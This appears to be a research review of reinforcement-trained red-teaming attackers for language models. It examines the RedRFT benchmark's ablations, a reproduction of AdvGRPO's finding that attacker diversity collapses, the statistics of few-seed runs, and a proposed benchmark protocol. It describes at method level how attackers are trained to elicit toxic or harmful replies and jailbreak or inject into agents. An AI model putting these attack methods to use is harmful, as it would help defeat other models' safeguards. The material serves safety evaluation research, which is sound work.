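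To isolate the constraint's effect, researchers could combine CRT's novelty reward with the adjustable weight, and DiveR-CT's novelty reward with a fixed weight. Three seeds on both tasks would require 12 new runs. They should also try several fixed weights, since the adjustable weight might perform better only because 1 was a poor choice of fixed weight. With five fixed weights for each novelty reward, the whole test would take 72 runs.

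The way RedRFT adjusts the weight raises another question. The usual rule is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,(J_{\text{gib}}-\tau_{\text{gib}})$$

where *J* is the average gibberish score, τ is the limit and η is a learning rate. With RedRFT's values of 0.1 for both τ and η, an average of 0.50 raises the weight λ by 0.04, and an average of 0.11 raises it by only 0.001. Zheng and colleagues found that a poorly chosen learning rate makes the weight swing widely and destabilises training. They replaced the rule with one that minimises

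$$-(1-y)\ln(1-\lambda)-y\ln\lambda$$

where *y* is 1 if the average exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The weight rises after a violation and falls when the attacker meets the constraint, regardless of how large the violation was. Zheng and colleagues report that the weight became much more stable and that the attacker wrote less gibberish while its toxicity scores stayed high.

The new rule smooths the usual one, which has no upper limit on λ, and keeps λ between 0 and 1. CRT's fixed gibberish weight has magnitude 1, so if the main experiments used the new rule, DiveR-CT never penalised gibberish more strongly than CRT did. Any advantage from the adjustable weight would then have to come from relaxing the penalty when gibberish is rare.

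The new rule also tends to settle where the weight λ equals the share of updates that violate the constraint. If an attacker needs a weight of 0.8 to keep gibberish near the limit, the rule will hold it there only if the average exceeds the limit, perhaps very slightly, at about 80% of updates. Because the weight can be stable while violations are frequent, researchers should report the gibberish scores alongside it, as Zheng and colleagues do in an appendix. A complete comparison would also give the usual rule its best learning rate.

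The comparison between CALM and DiveR-CT is cleaner because both use the same kind of gibberish constraint in RedRFT. Zheng and colleagues found the two methods comparable overall, though CALM found high-scoring prompts faster and its prompts were less diverse. They suggest that CALM's more frequent rewards could help with harder tasks that require more exploration.

The two methods still weight novelty differently. CALM's novelty reward has a weight of 0.1 at each of up to ten tokens, while DiveR-CT's has a weight of 1 at the end of the prompt. The total weights are similar for a ten-token prompt, but the rewards have different scales, so CALM may have learned faster because novelty had less influence on its training. Ten-token prompts are also too short to show how much a reward at every token helps with a long attack, where a single score at the end gives less information about each token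 choice.

### Batch size, LoRA and the KL penalty

Zheng and colleagues tried batches of 64, 128 and 256 prompts, split into mini-batches of 8, 16 or 32 for the update steps. They left out batches of 64 with mini-batches of 32 because training was unstable. For plain PPO, CRT and DiveR-CT, batches of 256 with mini-batches of 16 did best in most of the experiments.

If the number of queries and the mini-batch size are fixed, the total number of update steps stays almost the same. These calculations from RedRFT's settings show what does change.

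| Quantity | Batch of 64 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Batches in a run | 781 | 195 |
| Update steps on each batch | 16 | 64 |
| Total update steps | About 12,500 | About 12,500 |
| Earlier prompts sampled to judge novelty of wording | Up to 192 | Up to 768 |

The larger batch's better results therefore did not come from taking more steps. Zheng and colleagues attribute them to less noisy gradients, but each step averages over 16 prompts with either batch size. A larger batch might still help in other ways, for example by giving a better estimate of the typical reward. It also makes the attacker take four times as many steps before collecting new prompts, which could have made training less stable but apparently did not.

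For CRT and DiveR-CT, increasing the batch size also changes the novelty reward, because the program samples more earlier prompts for comparison. Plain PPO has no novelty reward, so its results are easier to interpret. A test on CRT could fix the sample at 768 prompts for every batch size to show whether the larger batch still has an advantage.

The evidence on LoRA and the KL penalty is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Zheng and colleagues call both necessary. But in the main comparison, which uses CRT, removing the KL penalty alone made little difference to the score, while removing both made it much worse.

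| How the attacker trains | With the KL penalty | Without the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Default | About the same |
| Without LoRA | Not part of the main comparison | Much worse |

These results suggest that CRT needs at least one of the two restraints in this set-up, but they do not show that it needs the KL penalty when it already has LoRA. The missing combination, the KL penalty without LoRA, would show whether the penalty can prevent the damage on its own. In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues write that both restraints improve performance across the methods, so the penalty may help some attackers more than it helped CRT.

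Removing the penalty may have had so little effect partly because its weight was only 0.001. Bullwinkel and colleagues use 0.1 in AdvGRPO, although the two programs may apply the penalty differently. If a program subtracted the penalty from the reward, a prompt that had become 100 times as likely as before would lose only about 0.005 at RedRFT's weight. A deduction that small would have little influence on an attacker that can earn a reward close to 1.

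Without LoRA, RedRFT trains only the last two of GPT-2's 12 blocks, not the full model. The listed learning rate is the same for both versions, although a given rate can move the original weights much further than LoRA's small added matrices. Training the last two blocks at several lower rates would show whether LoRA itself helped or whether the version without it took steps that were too large.

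### A new method trained on the evaluation score

Zheng and colleagues also used RedRFT to build a new attacker, also called RedRFT. They took their version of DiveR-CT and replaced its novelty reward with the entropy-based diversity score. Since the rest stayed the same, comparing the new attacker with DiveR-CT is much better controlled than comparing DiveR-CT with CRT. The new attacker beat both DiveR-CT and CRT by a large margin on the combined score for text continuation, but Zheng and colleagues describe its performance on instruction following only as comparable.

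The new attacker was trained to raise the same diversity score that the evaluation multiplies by toxicity, which gives it an advantage over methods trained on other measures of novelty. The result on text continuation shows that PPO can optimise this score directly, but not that a developer would find a wider range of failures. Even with its advantage, the attacker had no clear lead on the other task.

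A fairer test would use a measure that none of the attackers trained on, such as the Vendi score or the number of topics the successful prompts cover. Because RedRFT keeps the complete record of prompts, researchers could compute either measure without retraining the attackers. If the new method still had a large lead, that would be much better evidence that it improves red teaming.

Zheng and colleagues present this experiment mainly to show that RedRFT makes new methods quick to build and test, and it supports that claim well. Changing only the novelty reward produced a new attacker, which could then be readily compared with plain PPO and four existing methods that use the same PPO code.

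### Small models and cheap reruns

These findings all come from GPT-2 attackers and GPT-2-based targets, none of which has safety training comparable to a modern chat model's. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may have different weaknesses. The small scale is a particular problem for CRT, which did well against GPT-2 in earlier papers but lost much or all of its success against better-defended targets. RedRFT tests the methods where harmful replies are relatively easy to obtain, so it cannot show how they perform when almost every attempt earns a reward near zero.

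The short prompts limit the results too. Ten tokens leave little room for a story, a role or detailed instructions, all of which newer attackers use. The target's thirty-token limit leaves room for an insult but seldom for detailed help with something harmful. RedRFT's results therefore apply mainly to eliciting toxic language with short prompts.

The run length could also affect the ranking. RedRFT stops after 50,000 queries, while Zhao and colleagues ran DiveR-CT for 512,000 against a GPT-2 target. Because RedRFT's toxicity and diversity profiles include early failures, a method that learns slowly but eventually overtakes the others would look worse in RedRFT than in a longer experiment.

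In return, a RedRFT run takes only 30 to 60 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The main comparison of five methods on two tasks with three seeds needs 30 runs, or 15 to 30 hours. The 72-run test of the gibberish constraint would take three days at most. One AdvGame run at its limit of 48 hours on 16 GPUs uses 768 GPU-hours, at least 25 times as much as RedRFT's main comparison, though the hardware differs.

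That makes RedRFT good for finding errors and testing explanations. Researchers could rerun the main comparison with 20 seeds in four to eight days, or change one component at a time, which would take too much compute with larger models. If a difference between methods disappears in these experiments, it probably depends on small details of the set-up. Any remaining difference still needs to be tested against a safety-trained target, and the early experiments can help researchers choose which methods to test.

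### Has it become the common benchmark?

RedRFT has since been renamed. *OpenRedRL* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with the same architecture, aims and three main ablations, and gives a new address for the code. Zheng dates its publication in *Frontiers of Computer Science* to 4 March 2026. Its abstract is nearly identical to RedRFT's from June 2025, with "reinforcement learning" in place of "reinforcement fine-tuning", so OpenRedRL looks like the journal version of RedRFT rather than a separate benchmark that could confirm its findings.

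The new address shows that the project continued after the first paper, but not how actively anyone maintains the code. It also makes results slightly harder to reproduce, because those labelled RedRFT and OpenRedRL may come from the same program or from versions with different defaults. Users therefore need to state the repository and exact version they used.

By mid-May 2026, only two months after publication, the journal's page showed 178 accesses and no citations. These counts cover only the journal version, so they are weak evidence about use of the earlier paper or the code. The direction of newer research is more informative. AdvGRPO, SEMA and Tava's experiments all give the attacker a harmful goal and use requests or classifiers from HarmBench or AdvBench, and two of the three train with GRPO. Using RedRFT's default tasks and PPO program to compare these methods would have required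 substantial changes.

Other shared resources cover different parts of the problem. *RedBench*, for example, combines 37 existing datasets into 29,362 prompts, sorted into 22 risk categories and 19 domains. This helps researchers test models on the same range of requests, but two groups using it could still train their attackers in completely different ways.

Nine months after RedRFT first appeared, the 2026 abstract repeats that the lack of a unified benchmark hinders the field. RedRFT does offer a benchmark for small PPO attackers that choose their own harmful topics, so the claim that none exists for this kind of red teaming is, taken literally, out of date. But the experiments behind the leading 2026 methods do not share it. It also has no standard task for attackers that pursue assigned goals, hold a conversation or train alongside a defender, and these attackers still lack a common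 training benchmark.

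## Do repeated runs and reproductions agree?

The clearest attempt to repeat a finding about an RFT attacker tested a weakness rather than a success rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that AdvGRPO's attacker becomes less varied as it trains. In November 2026, Tava tested whether this also happens with a different target, a simpler reward and another way of training the defender.

The original finding didn't include a percentage that reproductions could be compared with. As evidence, Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that the randomness of the attacker's token choices fell during training, and that most of the prompts they inspected presented the request as material for a novel. Their diversity table compares three trained attackers, two of which used a remedy for the collapse, but it doesn't include an untrained attacker, so it can't show how much variety training removed.

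### A measure of lost variety

Tava trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the attacker and Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model, as the defender. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 AdvBench requests. It earned a reward only when the HarmBench classifier judged an attack successful. After every two attacker updates, Tava trained the defender once with DPO to prefer refusals to the harmful answers it had just given. Each run had 12 of these rounds, and Tava completed three runs with different seeds.

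After each update, the attacker also wrote eight prompts for each of 26 development requests, which it never trained on. The mean pairwise embedding distance between the prompts for one request is *d*. Attack Diversity Retention (ADR) is the trained attacker's spread divided by the untrained attacker's:

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Here *u* is the number of attacker updates and *b* is a request. An ADR of 1 means the attacker has kept all its original spread. In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so the final ADR was 0.60.

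Because the formula adds the distances before dividing, requests that started with more varied prompts count for more. If one request's distance falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and another's stays at 0.10, ADR is 0.625, although the average of the two ratios is 0.75. The measure also ignores similarity between requests, so an attacker that used the same eight templates for every request could keep a high ADR.

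Before training, Tava set the criteria for calling the attacker less diverse. ADR and its whole 95% interval had to be below 0.75, and first-attempt success against the untrained defender had to be at least 10 points above its starting level. The success condition matters because a broken attacker that repeats the same useless prompt would also have a low ADR. Other conditions limited invalid prompts and the defender's refusals of harmless requests.

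Tava checked the criterion every four rounds on newly sampled prompts:

| Round | Run | ADR (95% interval) | ADR matched for length | First-attempt success | Criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 1.29 | 0.42 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 0.84 (0.77–0.93) | 0.86 | 0.04 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 0.79 (0.71–0.87) | 0.99 | 0.35 | No |
| 8 | 1 | 0.67 (0.59–0.754) | 0.755 | 0.92 | No |
| 8 | 2 | 0.77 (0.69–0.88) | 0.89 | 0.38 | No |
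| 8 | 3 | 0.79 (0.70–0.89) | 0.99 | 0.58 | No |
| 12 | 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 12 | 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 | 0.58 | Yes |
| 12 | 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 | 0.77 | Yes |

The spread of prompts fell by 37% to 39% for all three attackers, but the decline took time. In the first run, the spread was slightly higher at round 4 than before training, and at round 8 the interval missed the threshold by only 0.004. Someone who stopped at round 4 could reasonably have concluded that Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding did not hold in this set-up.

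Longer prompts explain part of the decline. Even before training, the longest third of prompt pairs had smaller embedding distances than the shortest third, and training made the average prompt 1.16 to 2.07 times as long. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the three runs had final ADRs of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, a loss of about 30%. The upper ends of their intervals were 0.84, 0.751 and 0.80, so none of the runs would have met the criterion on this measure, but all three were clearly below 1.

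Matching for length was not part of the original plan, and it works poorly for long prompts because the longest category has no upper limit. In two runs, that category contained at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs for the second half of training. The second run is more informative. Its prompts grew by only 16%, yet it lost as much spread as the others, so length is unlikely to be the main cause of the loss.

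The attackers lost a similar amount of variety in each run, but the attacks they ended up writing differed. At the last update, hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successful attacks in the first run, 63% in the second and 32% in the third. A developer who ran only the first seed would have a much more lopsided picture of the target's weaknesses than one who ran only the third.

### What three runs can show about success

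First-attempt success varied far more than ADR did. At round 4, the three attackers succeeded on 11, 1 and 9 of the 26 development requests (42%, 4% and 35%). If every attacker had the same 27% chance of success on each request, the standard deviation between runs would be about 9 points. It was 20 points, so the attackers had probably learned at very different speeds.

The usual 95% interval for an average of *n* runs is

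$$\bar x\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}=0.27\pm4.30\times\frac{0.20}{\sqrt3}$$

which runs from about −0.23 to 0.77. No attacker can succeed on −23% of requests. The calculation allows this because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve with no upper or lower limit, which is a poor approximation for a rate that has to lie between 0 and 1. The same calculation for round 12 gives 0.39 to 1.08, which is impossible at the other end.

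Cutting the first interval off at zero would hide the problem without adding any information. The multiplier *t* is 4.30, compared with 1.96 for a very large number of runs, because three runs also give a poor estimate of how much runs vary. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the true standard deviation could be from 0.11 to 1.27, although a rate can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. Ten runs with the same average and spread would give an interval of 0.12 to 0.41.

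The three runs show that one attacker can fail almost completely at round 4 while another with the same settings succeeds on two-fifths of requests. They can't give a usefully precise estimate of the average attacker's success rate. A paper that compared two methods by training only one attacker with each could easily mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

### How to report a handful of runs

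Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) had studied this problem in reinforcement learning on video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, they ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small sets of those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. Median scores from so few runs varied enough to put the published ranking of some algorithms in doubt, and a reliable median needed about 50 to 100 runs.

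Few groups can do that many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend that papers report uncertainty intervals as well as averages and publish the score of every run. A graph of the share of runs above each score shows whether a good average comes from consistent results or a few exceptional ones. For experiments with many tasks, they recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores to limit the influence of outliers. They advise against dividing results into "significant" and "not significant", because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

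Some of this advice works less well for RFT. Three runs on 26 games give 78 scores, but three attackers trained against one target give only three, which is too few to have a meaningful middle half. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed scores, but they found these intervals too narrow with three runs.

A bootstrap draw from Tava's three round 4 scores has a 1 in 27 chance of being 0.04 three times, and the same chance of being 0.42 three times. Both chances are above 2.5%, so the 95% bootstrap interval runs from 0.04 to 0.42, the lowest and highest scores. If run scores are distributed symmetrically, the range of three runs contains the true average only 75% of the time. The bootstrap interval is therefore too narrow, and the bell-curve interval has an impossible endpoint, so with three runs, printing all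 three scores is more informative.

The intervals in Tava's own table also come from a bootstrap, but it resamples requests rather than runs. They estimate how ADR might change if the same trained attacker faced other requests, but don't account for the variation from training another attacker with a new seed.

Papers also need to use the same rule for choosing which score to report. Agarwal and colleagues describe how the algorithm CURL appeared to beat another, DER, because CURL's reported score came from its best evaluation rather than the end of training. When both were scored the same way, DER was probably better. An RFT paper could mislead readers in the same way by reporting its best seed. At round 4, Tava's best attacker had a success rate of 42%, while the average was 27%.

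Fixing the seed does not replace doing more runs, and it may not even make a single run repeatable. In a follow-up, Tava started two runs with the same seed and used identical settings for the first two attacker updates. In the first update, the average KL divergence from the original model was 2.23 in one run and 192 in the other. After the second update, the runs' ADRs were 0.915 and 1.074.

### A fourth run changes the estimate

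One follow-up run used the same set-up as the original three, so it tests how well their results predicted the next one. The final ADRs of the original three had a mean of 0.623 and a standard deviation of 0.013, which gives an interval of 0.59 to 0.66. The follow-up run ended at 0.516, below that interval.

Adding this run raises the standard deviation to about 0.05 and widens the interval to 0.51–0.68. The first three runs therefore agreed so closely partly by luck. The whole interval is still below 0.75, so the extra run supports the finding that diversity falls, but it makes the exact amount less certain.

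The fourth attacker also narrowed later. After 12 updates its ADR was 0.891, compared with 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 in the earlier runs. The planned analysis stopped there, and its interval for the change in ADR, from −0.209 to 0.002, just included zero. Tava then extended the run to 24 updates. This was a natural length because the earlier runs had the same number, but the decision was made after the first result was known, so the final score is weaker confirmation.

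Runs differ most early in training. Across the three original runs, the standard deviation of ADR was 0.30 over the first two updates, 0.16 over the next six and 0.03 over the last four. If researchers trained two methods three times each, and both varied this much, the average ADRs during updates 3 to 8 would have to differ by about 0.36 before the interval for the difference excluded zero. Over the last four updates, a difference of 0.07 would be enough, although the fourth run suggests that this figure is too low.

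The follow-up also included a run with a frozen defender, in which ADR fell to 0.496 after 12 updates and was 0.519 after 24. Diversity therefore fell in Tava's set-up whether or not the defender was learning. The frozen-defender run is directly relevant to the original finding because Bullwinkel and colleagues' diversity table comes from attackers trained against an unchanging GPT-4.1.

Tava concludes that defender updates delay the narrowing by about six attacker updates. The evidence for this is much weaker, since only one run had a frozen defender. After 12 updates, the four runs with a learning defender averaged an ADR of 0.763, with a standard deviation of 0.090. The bell-curve calculation gives a plausible range of 0.44 to 1.08 for a fifth such run. The frozen run's 0.496 is within that range, so the apparent delay could be ordinary variation between runs.

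Tava has a better-supported observation about where the narrowing begins. In all 72 attacker updates of the original runs, the successful prompts were more alike than the full set of valid prompts, so training on success alone should tend to favour a narrower set. The number of runs still matters more than the number of updates, because each update builds on the previous one. Tava acknowledges that the 72 updates are therefore not independent confirmations.

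### What Tava reproduced

Tava reproduced the direction of Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding under different conditions. The attacker's base model and the source of requests were the same, but much else changed:

| Choice | AdvGRPO | Tava |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's reward | GPT-4.1's ratings of the response and the prompt | Success or failure, from the HarmBench classifier |
| Attacker's instructions | Describe a strategy to follow | Leave the choice of strategy open |
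| Target | GPT-4.1, or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in co-training | Phi-4-mini-instruct |
| Defender's training | GRPO | DPO |
| Attacker at the start of co-training | Already trained to attack | Untrained |

These changes make the agreement more informative in one respect. AdvGRPO's reward for following an assigned strategy could by itself make the prompts more alike, but the prompts from Tava's attacker converged without one.

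Because of the same changes, Tava's results cannot confirm AdvGRPO's scores. Tava did not rerun the original program or test its reported success rates, its trained defenders or its comparison with SEMA. The diversity scores also differ. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker, trained without any remedy for the collapse, had an average embedding distance of 0.30 between eight prompts for the same request. Tava's attackers scored 0.22 to 0.24 before training and about 0.14 after it. By these scores, Bullwinkel and colleagues' collapsed attacker was more varied than Tava's untrained ones. Different embedding models or instructions could easily cause this, so the raw distances are not comparable.

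The reproduction is also not fully independent. Tava is not an author of the AdvGRPO paper but works at Microsoft, as does the whole AdvGRPO team. Researchers at the same company may share assumptions and tools that an outside group would not, though this is no reason to suspect the results.

The decision to stop also depended on the data. Tava ended training after round 12, partly for budget reasons, when the latest intervals in all three runs were already below 0.75. ADR can rebound; in the first run it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates. Stopping after a favourable reading therefore makes the final intervals look more certain than they are. The prompts sampled for the final checks only partly guard against this, because between 47% and 74% of them were identical to prompts from the preceding measurement.

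Tava had set aside 208 AdvBench requests and 172 HarmBench requests for a final test but did not score them. The result therefore comes from the 25 development requests that had enough valid prompts to compare, and it depends on one embedding model. A comparison of three-word sequences showed almost no change in the follow-up, but the prompts for each request shared so few sequences from the start that this measure could hardly detect one.

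Checking the results with a second embedding model would be simple and useful, but only Tava can do this on the existing prompts. The attacks, responses and trained weights are understandably private, because they could help people misuse models. Another group would have to train new attackers from the published settings, whereas outsiders can at least rerun RedRFT with the public code from Zheng and colleagues.

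### Other attempts to repeat attack results

Three searches of arXiv found no other study devoted to reproducing an RFT attacker, and no report of a failed rerun. The searches did not cover GitHub issues, blogs or news, where researchers are more likely to mention that someone's code didn't work. The lack of published failures is therefore very weak evidence that reruns usually succeed.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes attackers trained from Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers. Tava found a difference in the same direction, but the sizes of the two differences can't be compared because Tava's ADR also counts failed prompts. Adding a diversity reward improved both success and diversity in some runs, but made others collapse into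 very poor attackers. Reporting only the best run would make this reward look much more reliable than it is.

For jailbreaks more generally, *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to turn 30 published attacks into working code, matching each paper's evaluation settings where possible. The reproduced success rates were on average only 0.26 points above the published ones, but individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, was 5.7 points. AdvGRPO's lead over SEMA on HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1 is only slightly larger, at 6.5 points, so a lead of this size might disappear when the attacks are reimplemented.

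Fang and colleagues' procedure also inflates the average slightly. If a reproduction fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, the agents tried to repair it and kept the new version if it scored at least as well. They did not try to repair reproductions that scored 10 points too high. This is a sensible way to build strong attacks, but it removes some of the failures that a study of reproducibility should count.

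Some results have become impossible to check because the target or the attack text is unavailable. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) examined six papers on attacks against AI systems that operate a computer, including RL-Hammer, which trains its attacker by reinforcement learning. In four of the six, the target model had been retired and the researchers had not released the attack text. Saban had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a target in two of the papers, but Anthropic withdrew it first.

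Saban instead wrote approximations of the published techniques by hand and tried them on two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the 40 attempts succeeded. Saban attributes the high published success rates largely to wording found through reinforcement learning, which the handwritten versions lack. But the newer models might also have resisted the original wording, and Saban could not test this without the original text.

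Saban also tested a simple random search that the AutoInject paper had used as a baseline for its RFT attacker. The search failed in all 100 attempts, but these covered only 20 combinations of task, starting text and model, with five attempts at each. Saban did not retrain the RFT attacker itself because it would have cost too much. The results of AutoInject and RL-Hammer therefore remain unchecked, and the 100 failures are not a failed reproduction of either paper.

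## What would a common benchmark have to specify?

General jailbreak benchmarks fix the requests and often the judge, while RedRFT fixes the training code for small PPO attackers. A common benchmark for RFT would have to fix all three. Researchers who compare optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, have faced much the same problem. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) criticises weak baselines, unclear tuning procedures, and new optimisers introduced alongside changes to the model. It reports results from AlgoPerf, a benchmark that has had a public competition and a revision, so its costs and mistakes are documented.

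A protocol for RFT can borrow many of its rules from AlgoPerf and red-teaming research. The rules marked "new" in the table below are untested proposals for cases that neither source covers.

### What the score should measure

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers comparing attack success rates define what they are measuring, make sure the quantities behind the scores are comparable, check that the requests are harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method.

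For RFT, the definition has to cover training as well as the requests, the success criteria and the attacker's access to the target. A suitable success rate for *K* attempts per request is

$$\alpha_K=\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[1-\big(1-p_S(P)\big)^K\right]$$

Here *P* is a request from the population 𝒟, *S* is the seed of a training run, and *p* is the chance that the resulting attacker succeeds in one independent attempt. The average over seeds is new, and without it the score would measure one trained attacker rather than the training method.

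For scores to be comparable, a benchmark would also have to give each attack the same number of attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that rewrites requests scored 64% against the Vicuna model, and DeepInception, which uses a science-fiction template, scored 32%. But the rewriting attack could use up to 25 responses and DeepInception only one. When both were limited to five, the rewriting attack scored 16% and DeepInception 66%. That change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

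A benchmark can report attack success at several query budgets instead of picking one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) does this for a public competition with about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. With one query, the models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of the tested behaviours. With ten, most models were close to 100%, so a score at 100 queries alone would have hidden most of the differences between them. For RFT, researchers can also save each attacker at several points in training, say after 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 target replies, and score every saved version. This would show, without any extra training, whether an attacker that learns slowly eventually overtakes one that learns quickly.

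Reviewers should decide whether a compliant answer to each request would break a written rule. They should also send the unmodified requests to the target. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined data from Chu and colleagues in which unmodified requests in some categories succeeded 80% to 94% of the time. One of these requests only asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

A common benchmark would have to give unmodified requests as many attempts as it gives the attackers. When *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tried 50 unmodified requests on Llama 2, its strictest judge found no successes with one response per request. With 100 responses per request, the same judge counted 50% of the requests as successes, and an informal manual check found about 42%. A trained attacker that scored 45% with 100 attempts might therefore be no better than repeating the unmodified requests.

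A judge's false positives also accumulate over repeated attempts at the same request, so human reviewers should check every attempt for a sample of requests, as well as individual responses.

A common benchmark should also check whether the attacker achieved its assigned goal. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained attackers against the safety filters of a financial-services system. Manual checks showed that rewards could overstate the number of successes. In some cases, the judge credited the attacker with breaching the targeted policy when it had not. For example, leaking a customer's phone number is a real failure, but it isn't a success for an attacker that was supposed to obtain something else. Liu and colleagues assembled these cases to test judges, so the cases do not show how common the error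 is.

### The protocol

| Item | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Fixed open-weight versions, with file hashes, standing instructions, temperature and reply length | HarmBench and JailbreakBench; hashes are new |
| Requests | Separate training, development and test sets, plus a test set from another source | Tava; keeping paraphrases in the same set is new |
| Attacker's starting model | The same for everyone in the shared comparison; always report its score before training | AdvGRPO's comparison with untrained models |
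| Training budget | Limits on target replies, reward-model calls and GPU-hours, with tuning included in the open comparison | AlgoPerf counts tuning time; the other limits are new |
| Evaluation budget | 1, 10 and 100 attempts per request | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* |
| Permitted rewards | Any reward that does not use the final judge or the test requests | JailbreakBench; HarmBench |
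| Final judge | One that no attacker trained on, kept private until scoring | *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*; secrecy is new |
| Human labels | 100 counted successes and 100 counted failures for each method and target | Chouldechova and colleagues; the numbers are new |
| Scores | Success and diversity reported separately, with diversity measured on successful prompts | CRT and DiveR-CT; the ban on a combined score is new |
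| Seeds | Five training runs per method and target, with every result published | AlgoPerf; Tava |
| Intervals | One for variation between training runs, another for variation between requests | New combination |
| Logs | Every attempt, with its seed, request, training stage, judge score and cost | Chouldechova and colleagues; the list of fields is new |

To protect the split between training and test requests, Tava stored a hash of each set, a short code that changes if the file changes. A mismatch stopped the run. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* has the same three kinds of set and adds a test set of unfamiliar goals with 29,400 input prompts, compared with 1,000 for the familiar goals.

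The attacker's starting model matters because some models refuse to write attacks. Liu and colleagues started from a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b modified to refuse less. If a rival started from the ordinary version, part of any difference in the final scores could come from that modification.

The reward rules also have to cover technical failures. Liu and colleagues give no credit when the target returns nothing or the program cannot read the judge's score, and they leave these cases out of the training update. Otherwise, an attacker could learn to crash the target.

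A common benchmark also needs a rule for failed training runs. Tava decided before training when to stop a broken run, and would have counted any stopped run as a failure without replacing it. AlgoPerf instead scores the median of five repetitions, which suits a contest over typical training time. In red teaming, the median would hide two collapsed attackers out of five, and a developer who can do only one run would want to know how often runs collapse.

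Ranking methods by how quickly they reach a fixed success rate would be a mistake too, because the ranking can depend on the rate chosen. AlgoPerf gives a submission credit only for the tasks on which it reaches a target score. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, an optimiser called Muon rose from sixth place to first. A red-teaming benchmark should instead publish the whole curve of success rate against budget.

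Detailed logs let other researchers change these choices later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs were not sufficient. RFT logs should also record the exact code, software packages and models, as Tava's did.

### A shared optimiser and an open contest

If a paper proposes a better novelty reward, the benchmark should keep everything except that reward the same. A claim to offer the best attacker needs a different test, in which researchers are free to choose the training algorithm, the starting model and all the settings.

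The shared-optimiser comparison can follow RedRFT, in which methods differ only in their intrinsic reward and constraint. AlgoPerf's software enforces a similar rule by letting submissions change the weight updates, data selection and batch size, but not the model. An RFT submission would supply a reward function, the reward weights and any constraint, and the maintainers' program would run everything else.

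This would exclude some good ideas. The GFlowNet attacker, for instance, replaces the reinforcement learning objective, so it could enter only the open contest. A shared program can also favour one method by accident. In AlgoPerf, the PyTorch and JAX versions of the winning optimiser reached the target on different sets of tasks, which Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute to differences in speed between the two frameworks. The maintainers should therefore rerun the leading methods in a second program before crediting the idea behind a method for its results.

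In the open contest, teams could tune the whole system within a fixed budget. For example, each team might get 200,000 target replies for tuning, after which the maintainers would train five attackers with 50,000 replies each. One team might use its replies for four full-length trials and another for 20 short ones. Limits on GPU-hours and reward-model calls would stop teams from replacing target replies with large amounts of other computation.

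A method could win a comparison in which all attackers use a shared program, but lose an open comparison that allows any system. For example, a novelty reward might improve every attacker built with the shared program, yet a different system with a plain reward and a better optimiser might find more failures. A researcher choosing a component would care about the shared comparison, while a developer choosing a tool would care about the open one.

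### Fifty training runs before any tuning

A small version of the shared comparison might test five methods against two targets, with five seeds for each pairing. This requires 50 training runs, all with settings chosen in advance. The human sample would contain 2,000 labels, or 4,000 judgements if two reviewers assess each label. At two minutes per judgement, the review would take about 130 hours.

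Five seeds per method would be enough to detect only large differences. The first-attempt success rates of Tava's three attackers had a standard deviation of about 14 points at round 12. If two methods each varied that much between runs, their averages over five runs would have to differ by about 20 points before a 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

More seeds cannot correct for unequal tuning. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of randomly chosen settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 20 settings will score about 9 points above the average setting. If researchers try 20 settings for a new method but only one arbitrary setting for the baseline, the new method will lead by about 9 points on average. Because the better settings really are better, the lead will appear again with every new seed.

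This kind of bias has affected published results elsewhere. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tuned 11 optimisers fairly before comparing them, and most of the speed-ups claimed over the standard choice, AdamW, disappeared. In AlgoPerf's 2026 ranking, a submission whose settings made it practically the same as AdamW came second, so a carefully tuned baseline beat most of the newer methods.

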